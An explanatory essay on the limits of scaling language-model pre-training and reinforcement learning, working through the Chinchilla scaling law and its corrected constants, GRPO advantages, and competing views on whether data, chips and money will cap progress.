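# Limits of scaling pre-training and reinforcement learning

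## How language models are trained and what a scaling law says

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Developers train the model in two main stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Scaling means using more computing power in either stage, usually along with a larger model and more data.

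Scaling became a research subject in its own right because its effect on pre-training is so regular. As training scales up, a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers can fit on small training runs and extend to large ones. They disagree about how much further the curve continues, whether enough text exists to follow it, and whether a model gets better only at the kinds of task it trains on.

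### Predicting the next token

A language model reading the sentence "Rain delayed the match." predicts each token from the ones before it. After "Rain", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give "delayed" a probability of 0.05, then "the" 0.5, "match" 0.1 and the full stop 0.4. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the four errors here are 3.00, 0.69, 2.30 and 0.92. The error is zero if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and becomes very large as that probability approaches zero.

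The average of the four, 1.73, is the loss on this sentence. Pre-training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower that average over billions or trillions of tokens, and researchers then measure the loss on text kept out of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, as Chang explains in the lecture slides *Scaling Laws for LLMs*. A loss of 1.73 gives a perplexity of about 5.6, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

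Small differences in loss are easy to underestimate. A drop of 0.08 per token multiplies the probability that a model gives to a hundred-token passage by e^8, or nearly three thousand.

Two numbers fix the size of a pre-training run. The first is N, the count of the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The other is D, the count of tokens the model trains on. Training compute, C, follows from these. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

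C ≈ 6ND

The shortcut for estimating training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations layer by layer for six models and found that the shortcut was accurate to within about 10%. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 5.9 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP).

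### The Chinchilla law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to smaller training runs to predict the results of larger ones. The laws for language models came from the two papers just named. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always changes the other by the same ratio, whatever the starting point. Each doubling of model size, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The team's formulas included no minimum loss above zero, although the team accepted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

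Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, put a floor in. They trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula is usually named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the same researchers went on to build. E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would make errors, and no amount of compute can reduce the loss below E. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text, and B/D^β is the loss added because it was trained on too little text. The formula assumes that every token is new to the model, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues point out in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), so it overstates how much training on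 repeated text lowers the loss.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model-size term comes to 0.08 and the data term to 0.16:

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94 (adding before rounding)

If the model stays the same size and trains on ten times the data, 14 trillion tokens, compute also goes up tenfold. The first two terms stay the same, and the data term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.9, to just under 0.09. The loss falls to about 1.86. Another tenfold increase, to 140 trillion tokens, would bring it to 1.82. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by about half as much. With unlimited data, the same model's loss would level off at 1.77, because the model-size term would still add 0.08. Only an infinitely large model with infinite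 data would reach 1.69.

The scaling law itself predicts diminishing returns, with the loss curve flattening as compute rises, so a flattening curve alone is not evidence that scaling has broken down. Evidence of a breakdown would be a large run that ended with a loss well above the one the law predicted.

### How to divide the compute

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed about the best balance. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan's group would make the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann's group would make each about 3.2 times larger. Hoffmann's group traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments made during training and is gradually lowered over a run. Kaplan's group had used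 the same learning-rate schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Most of the models Kaplan's group trained were also very small.

In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, using less text for the larger models. At each budget, the final loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. Smaller models were too small for the budget, and larger ones had seen too little text. As the budget grew, the best model size and the amount of training text grew in roughly equal proportion.

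They then tested the result against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the fitted laws, the same compute was better spent on a model about four times smaller, trained on over four times as much text, so they trained one, Chinchilla. The published formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla did predict text better than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts, although Chinchilla's makers warned that it had more chances to see the test material because it was trained on four times more data.

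Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. It is meant to give the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. A company with millions of users pays for every answer, and smaller models cost less to run, so developers now deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the ratio suggests, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

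### The corrected constants

The worked example uses the published constants, which are somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original training runs from a figure in Hoffmann's paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They excluded five outliers, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants did not fit the recovered data. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The more serious fault was that the fitting program had stopped before it found the best fit, which one of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed.

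The new fit is E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It changes the worked example more than a minor correction would.

| 70-billion-parameter model trained on | Predicted loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Predicted loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 14 trillion tokens | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| 140 trillion tokens | 1.82 | 1.91 |
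| unlimited new text | 1.77 | 1.90 |

On the corrected fit, the floor is higher, Chinchilla was already closer to it, and training on ten times more text lowers the loss by 0.04, compared with 0.08 under the published constants. Estimates of how much pre-training can still improve depend partly on these constants, which are not known very precisely. B is estimated at about 2,100, with a standard error of about 1,300. The standard error on E is 0.03, about a fifth of the 0.16 gap between Chinchilla and the floor.

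The correction also resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. At the best split of a compute budget, moving a little compute between model size and data leaves the loss unchanged. With C = 6ND, this happens when α times the model-size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants give products of 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that the model should have trained on much more text. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that those constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter. The new constants give 0.028 for both products and a best ratio of about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods and with the model DeepMind trained.

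Even a well-fitted law may not hold at larger scales or under different training conditions. The fits use runs of at most 16 billion parameters and about 500 billion tokens, so the lower rows of the table lie far outside the data. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw a slight bend in the relation between compute and the best model size, which a pure power law would not have. The constants also depend on the training method and the text, and they have held up much less well than the law's general form. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed published scaling laws and found that studies disagree even on the best ratio of tokens to parameters, and that the choice of equation, training setup and optimization method can each change the fitted law.

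### Reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check

A base model continues text. It has no particular tendency to solve the problem it is given, because plenty of text on the internet contains wrong answers or unanswered questions. RL changes what training rewards. In the form of RL that matters most for scaling, the reward is verifiable, meaning that a program can compute it by checking whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests.

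A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and others credit their colleague Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. One round of GRPO works as follows.

The model is given a problem, such as adding up all the multiples of 7 between 1 and 100. The answer is 735. The model writes eight separate attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random, according to the probabilities it has assigned. A program reads the final answer of each attempt and awards 1 for 735 and 0 for anything else. Suppose two attempts are right and six are wrong.

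The average reward in the group is 2/8, or 0.25. Each right attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. In the usual form, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out, the program then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.43. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation

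The two right attempts each get an advantage of +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Two mechanisms keep the change small. One caps how much a single update can gain from shifting any token's probability, and the other penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. Training then moves on to the next problem.

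An attempt's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other attempts at the same problem, which is why, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often draw many more samples per problem with this method than with older ones. The advantage of a successful attempt also varies greatly with the problem's difficulty. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65, which strongly reinforces something the model rarely does. If seven succeed, each gets only +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

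The case where all eight attempts fail is a problem because hard tasks are where improvement is most wanted. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it a critical challenge for the whole family of methods. One variant, DAPO, filters such tasks out. Another, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation to remove a bias, but that doesn't help when every attempt fails. The method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, so what RL can teach a base model depends partly on its pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

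The two stages of training also differ in how much feedback they provide per unit of compute. Pre-training scores the model at every token. In the reinforcement learning example above, the model might write thousands of tokens per attempt and receive a single 1 or 0 at the end. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if an attempt contains a wrong step but still ends at 735, training makes that step more likely along with the good ones. The effect of these wrongly rewarded steps averages out only over many problems and many groups.

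None of this requires people to write out worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a base model, with rewards only for correct results and for following the required format. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added other stages, including a later round of RL in which neural networks scored answers for helpfulness and safety, which no program can check. The Chinchilla formula covers neither kind of RL, so the effect of additional RL compute is measured separately and has its own curve.

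### Three claims that often pass for one

People who say that "scaling works" may mean that loss falls predictably as compute grows, that ability (the score on some task people care about) rises predictably, or that ability extends to kinds of task that were not in the training, which researchers call transfer. Someone can accept the claim about loss and reject the one about transfer without contradiction, and several people in this debate do roughly that.

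The claim about loss has the best support. The formulas describe loss, and the comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher tested the claim at a size well beyond that of the runs used to fit the formulas.

Ability is harder to forecast than loss. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy or unimportant, while the answer to a mathematics problem may depend on two or three of them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, a large gain from better use of the same compute. The formula gives a predicted loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, but it doesn't predict the MMLU score. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. In college mathematics, Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%, though a gap of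 that size on a single subject may be partly chance.

Lovelace and colleagues found a similarly loose link between loss and ability in much smaller models. In two of their three comparisons, a model with lower perplexity than another did slightly worse on a measure averaged over 19 language tasks. In all three, though, the model with the lowest perplexity also did best on the tasks. Large differences in loss clearly go with differences in ability, but the link is weaker when the differences in loss are small. *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that even where researchers extrapolate a trend successfully, it is not clear how the trend translates into different behaviour.

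The early scaling work has one result on transfer. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other collections. The loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell in step with the loss on the training text. So better prediction of one kind of English prose brought better prediction of other kinds. This does not show that practice at one task improves performance at another. That limitation matters most for RL, because pre-training text touches nearly every subject that people write about, whereas RL tasks cover only those for which somebody has built a way of scoring the attempts.

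## The view that scaling still works

Two people who oversee the training of frontier models have made the fullest case that scaling still works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that lower pre-training loss has brought new abilities before, and he expects it to do so again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that RL will produce general ability in the same way once it covers enough kinds of tasks.

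Both companies sell language models, and Anthropic is publicly traded, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026). Both men therefore have a commercial interest in people believing that the next model will be better. Some of their opponents have interests too. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta that scaling language models alone would not lead to human-level AI, and he has since launched a start-up to build something else. The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

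### Better compression, new abilities

Pachocki set out his argument in November 2026, in an essay in which OpenAI also published the losses of its base models. He calls a pre-trained model a compressor, and uses the word interchangeably with "predictor". The two are equivalent because a program can store a token in about −log₂(p) bits if the model gives it probability p, so the space a text takes up is proportional to the model's loss on it. In the earlier example, "Rain delayed the match.", the four tokens after "Rain" need 4.3, 1.0, 3.3 and 1.3 bits, about 10 in total, while an ordinary text file uses 152 bits for the same 19 characters. Anyone with a copy of the model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly.

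People who expect compression to bring ability usually reason that a model soon runs out of easy patterns to learn, such as which words tend to follow which. To compress the text further, it has to predict things like the last line of a long calculation, and the most reliable way to predict that line is to do the calculation.

Pachocki's own evidence is historical. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. More recent models are far better at cybersecurity and mathematics. These abilities appeared as the base models got better at prediction, without OpenAI designing each one in. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted the loss at which each would appear.

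On this account, developers next use prompting, finetuning (further training on selected examples) and RL to draw out abilities that are already latent in the base model, a process called "elicitation". Pachocki's main example is chain of thought, which GPT-4 could already do to some extent. OpenAI then trained for it deliberately, which led to today's reasoning models. He made a similar point in 2025, when he said that reasoning models "are rooted in a model that has learned through pre-training" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*).

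Pachocki also gives a reason why progress might speed up. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and after it upgraded to a better base model, solutions began to arrive one after another. He thinks pre-training research could change similarly, conceivably as soon as 2027, because the field has often taken years to notice simple ideas.

The history is suggestive, but it covers only a few models, which differed in size, data and later training as well as in loss. It also can't be used to forecast a particular ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

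Another difficulty is that ability can rise while loss stays the same, as Pachocki concedes for chain-of-thought reasoning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training but doesn't reflect what RL adds. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports that, in his comparison of OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but also a lower score on an index of ability.

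One reply, based on Pachocki's account, is that GPT-4.5 may have had more latent ability but less training to bring it out. But latent ability is hard to observe until training brings it out, so a fair test would give two base models the same RL and then compare them.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, made a general form of this argument before ChatGPT. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". His explanation is partly economic. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as though the amount available were fixed, which leaves building in expertise as almost the only way to improve a system. This helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and a method that uses more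 computation overtakes the one built on expertise.

His first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once designed detectors for edges and simple shapes by hand, but later replaced them with neural networks that learn their own features.

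Pre-training looks like another case of this. It has one simple objective, builds in very little linguistics, and gets better results with more compute. Sutton's essay doesn't settle whether predicting text is the right objective, though. The Go programs could generate new games for as long as they had computing power, whereas a language model in pre-training learns mostly from a stock of text that people have already written. Sutton wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on human writing fits his description of what he didn't want. He also chose his examples from successes, with hindsight, so they don't show how often relying on more computation failed.

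### Amodei's analogy with early pre-training

Amodei reached a similar conclusion in 2017, in a document he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believes it (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He thinks clever techniques matter little compared with a few basics: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at scale, and numerical stability. Predicting text is one such objective, and reaching a goal in RL is another. He says Anthropic sees steady gains from RL on a wide variety of tasks.

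Amodei argues from the history of pre-training that those gains will spread. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on roughly a billion words of literary text, much of it fan fiction, as he remembers it. Getting better at predicting that text did not help much with other kinds. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and that model generalized broadly. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices. It continued the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, though it had not been trained on the task in that form.

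He thinks RL is now partway through the same transition. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. "I think then we're going to increasingly get generalization," he told Patel. On this view, the main purpose of building an RL environment for some office program is to add variety to the training, as another web page does in pre-training, rather than to teach the model that program.

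Patel was not fully convinced. He said that Sutton himself is sceptical of language models, and paraphrased Sutton's objection as being that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need specially built environments to learn Excel or a web browser. Amodei agreed that sample efficiency is a puzzle, since models train on trillions of tokens and people learn from far fewer words, but he guessed that it doesn't matter. Human brains start with structure from evolution, whereas a model starts from random numbers, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's learning. A trained model can then learn a good deal from the text it is given, without further training.

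The analogy has weak points. GPT-2 was both more than ten times larger than GPT-1 and trained on broader text, so the comparison can't show how much the broader text contributed. OpenAI could also take varied text from the existing web, whereas somebody has to build RL tasks and a way to score them. Amodei says Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, which would be important if outsiders could confirm it.

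Amodei and Pachocki also disagree about what RL does. Pachocki thinks it mostly brings out abilities learned in pre-training, while Amodei treats it as a second process that can produce general ability as it scales. If Amodei is right, progress could continue for some time even if pre-training slowed. If RL only brings out existing abilities, a pre-training slowdown would eventually limit everything built on it.

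### Was the stall temporary?

By late 2024, the press was declaring scaling dead. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025 to a lukewarm reception. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 then used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times more than the last. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's published losses that the company's pre-training changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. So OpenAI's pre-training probably did stall, but people who think scaling still works dispute the reason.

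People who think scaling still works first cite a shortage of chips to explain why GPT-5 fell below the old trend in training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* set out this explanation in October 2025. Staying on the trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run needed at least 200,000 GPUs (the chips used for training), and probably more, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. The run would have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning training offered comparable gains for a small fraction of the compute, so it was a better use of scarce chips.

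All of those figures are outside estimates, but two former OpenAI employees publicly supported the general account. Bob McGrew, once the company's chief research officer, wrote that "pre-training isn't dead", and the researcher Rohan Pandey pointed out that data centres for a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 take time to build.

Much more hardware has since come into use. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on about 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, Texas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expects the next model to use 400,000. This is consistent with a delay but doesn't prove one. The GPUs used in Abilene number only a fifth of the stock that You estimated for early 2025, so a shortage in the total number of chips can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI may have lacked newer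 chips, enough chips in one place, or enough chips it could spare.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. In a footnote to his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI systems automating the work. His account is first-hand, but he is an interested party and doesn't break down how much each factor contributed.

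The story about failed training runs has weaker support. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commentator gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and links to an industry newsletter. The post also cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing "Spud", a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and had spare compute waiting, one would expect a sudden jump. The commentator offers this as the default explanation, without claiming it is definitely true.

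Compute may also matter less than the hardware explanation implies. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. That is under a tenth of the compute needed for the run that OpenAI supposedly lacked the chips for, so better methods must account for some of the models' improvement.

Developers certainly saw the data shortage coming. Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward for large language* reported in December 2024 that new training data had become scarce. Tworek, who led the work on OpenAI's first reasoning model, responded that "we can scale multiple different things", including the computing a model does while it answers. Outside commentators go further and argue that the companies, with years of warning, must have found ways to get more from the same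 text. This is a reasonable guess based on the companies' incentives, but they could have foreseen the shortage and still failed to solve it.

### What would count against it

Pachocki predicts that OpenAI's models will gain further "transformative capabilities" when their loss on the company's own code falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The model that began to solve open mathematics problems had a loss of about 0.76. He says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, which makes the prediction rather easy to satisfy, since people find something new in most new models. But if base models reached a loss in that range and no amount of prompting or RL produced more than slightly better versions of existing skills, the prediction would fail and the link between compression and new abilities would look much weaker.

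A flattening loss curve would not be enough to refute this view, since the Chinchilla formula already predicts one. Pachocki adds that smaller improvements in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the irreducible loss. He offers no evidence for this, and if it is true, shrinking improvements would not count against the view, though most people would check for them first. But if hardware and botched runs alone caused the stall, new large runs should end close to the loss that the scaling law predicts. A sound run that clearly missed that prediction would be hard to reconcile with the view.

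Amodei told Patel that models would handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two years, and gave a 90% chance that there would be "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten. His remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. His forecast would fail if models mastered everything a program can check but improved only partway on the rest.

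A warning sign could appear well before then. If breadth works in RL as it did in pre-training, each new kind of task should need less training of its own than the one before. If developers instead still have to build a separate environment for every program and profession they want a model to handle, RL isn't repeating the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

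## The view that data and money set the limit

Many people who expect scaling to run out accept the scaling laws. They agree that a larger run on enough new text would produce a better model, but they doubt that anyone can keep supplying the text and paying for the runs. Amodei and Pachocki could be right about the scaling laws and still lack the text or money to train much larger models.

### One internet

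The best-known statement of this view comes from Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. He made it in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, while accepting a "Test Of Time" award for a 2014 paper (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Reuters). Sutskever had ended his original talk on the paper by claiming that a very large network trained on a very large dataset was guaranteed to succeed. Ten years later he told the conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*.

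His reason was that better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters keep adding compute, while "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data". The comparison isn't exact, since data, unlike oil, can be copied. The Decoder suggested that he meant the knowledge a model can extract from the data, which copying doesn't increase.

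Sutskever named three possible successors to pre-training: agents, synthetic data (text that models produce) and more computation when a model is used. He did not predict that AI would stop improving, but he was vague about how these successors would work and said that even figuring out what synthetic data means is a big challenge.

His claim that data is not growing is too strong if taken literally, because people keep writing. But the stock of web text grows by roughly the same amount each year, whereas training compute multiplies. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that compute grows fivefold each year, based on data from 2010 to 2022. Under the Chinchilla law, the best amount of training text grows with about the square root of compute, so five times the compute needs about 2.2 times the text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training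 Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found nearly the same relation in models that learn to fill in masked tokens in any order, which needed two to five times more text for the same compute.

Suppose a run today uses 1% of all usable text, and people add a tenth of today's stock every year. After five years, the best run would need 56% of today's stock, with 150% available. After six, it would need 125%, with 160% available. After seven, it would need 280%, but only 170% would be available. These percentages are invented, but doubling both the stock and the yearly addition would postpone the shortage by less than a year, so a twofold error in an estimate of the real stock wouldn't matter much.

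### The price of each step

Unlike a shortage of text, which limits pre-training, a shortage of money would limit every method that depends on compute. The economic argument starts from the shape of the scaling curves. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that the graphs in the 2020 scaling-law paper have logarithmic axes. Each equal distance to the right multiplies compute by the same factor, so a line that seems to show steady progress can hide steeply rising costs.

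Kaplan and colleagues followed some of their trends across more than seven orders of magnitude. In a series of seven tenfold increases, the last costs a million times as much as the first. Researchers could ignore this growth in cost while training runs were small.

A worked example shows what happens when they are large. Gundlach and colleagues write the Chinchilla law for a run that divides its compute in the best way:

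L = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

At an assumed price of one dollar per 10^17 FLOP, a one-billion-dollar run uses about 10^26 FLOP. Three tenfold increases in spending at that price give the following losses.

| Cost of run | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Fall in loss | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10^26 | 1.800 | – | – |
| $10 billion | 10^27 | 1.770 | 0.030 | $9 billion |
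| $100 billion | 10^28 | 1.749 | 0.021 | $90 billion |
| $1 trillion | 10^29 | 1.734 | 0.015 | $900 billion |

With the corrected constants, the falls in loss would be smaller still, but the argument holds even if the gains don't shrink. If every tenfold increase in spending brought an equal step in ability, the third step would still cost a hundred times as much as the first, and a fourth would require a ten-trillion-dollar run. If Pachocki is right about larger leaps near the irreducible loss, the later steps might be worth far more than the earlier ones, but somebody would still have to fund them before seeing the result.

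AI companies' budgets are still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If Anthropic's growth continued at that rate, its spending would pass $1 trillion a year in a little over two years and reach $10 trillion in four, about a third of the annual output of the United States.

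The supply of chips sets another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute can grow faster than the supply if they take a larger share, but that share can grow only three- to fivefold before it reaches 100%.

If budgets stopped growing, progress would slow rather than stop. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute on a fixed budget takes almost seven years. At the historical growth rate of fivefold a year, it took about 17 months.

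Investors might also stop investing well before they run out of money. Gundlach and colleagues compare a frontier developer, whose spending grows 3.57-fold each year, with a small one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The frontier developer's lead in loss widens at first, peaks after a little over three years by their formula, and then shrinks, because both are approaching the same irreducible loss. If this is right, each new multiple of spending buys a smaller advantage over competitors who spent much less.

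Evidence from the real market supports this only in part. Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models, priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, had moved much closer to the best models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. When they compared models by parameter count, the evidence was inconclusive. If they used the scaling exponent from the 2020 paper, the peak would also come much later, after about ten years. They are unsure whether their analysis applies to RL and synthetic data, which change what a model learns as well as how well it learns it.

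### Ord's forecast for reinforcement learning

RL seemed to avoid these costs because it greatly improved models while adding little to the training bill. In November 2025, Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL was cheap only because developers had started with very little of it. The table shows how the cost of a tenfold increase in RL changes as RL catches up with pre-training, with pre-training compute fixed at 1.

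| RL compute | Total training compute | Effect of the last tenfold increase on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the first two rows to illustrate the move from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to its successor, o3. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its RL compute had already caught up with its pre-training compute, and Ord thought the other leading companies were probably not far behind. He estimated that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total training cost by about a million.

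He also guessed that RL would need an increase of that size to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity.

Ord therefore expected that ten or a hundred times more RL would bring perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which gains would no longer be cheap. Improvement would then have to come mainly from inference compute, with models writing increasingly long reasoning before they answer. Training is a one-off cost, but if a model needs thirty times as many tokens to reach a higher score, every use at that level costs about thirty times as much.

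The argument about the low starting level is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute, but the comparison with a GPT generation is much weaker. Ord based it on OpenAI's graphs of performance on a mathematics exam and other researchers' estimates of how inference trades off against training, and he called the result an educated guess. He also assumed that pre-training had stalled. Cotra and Denain's later estimate of OpenAI's progress suggests that the stall didn't last.

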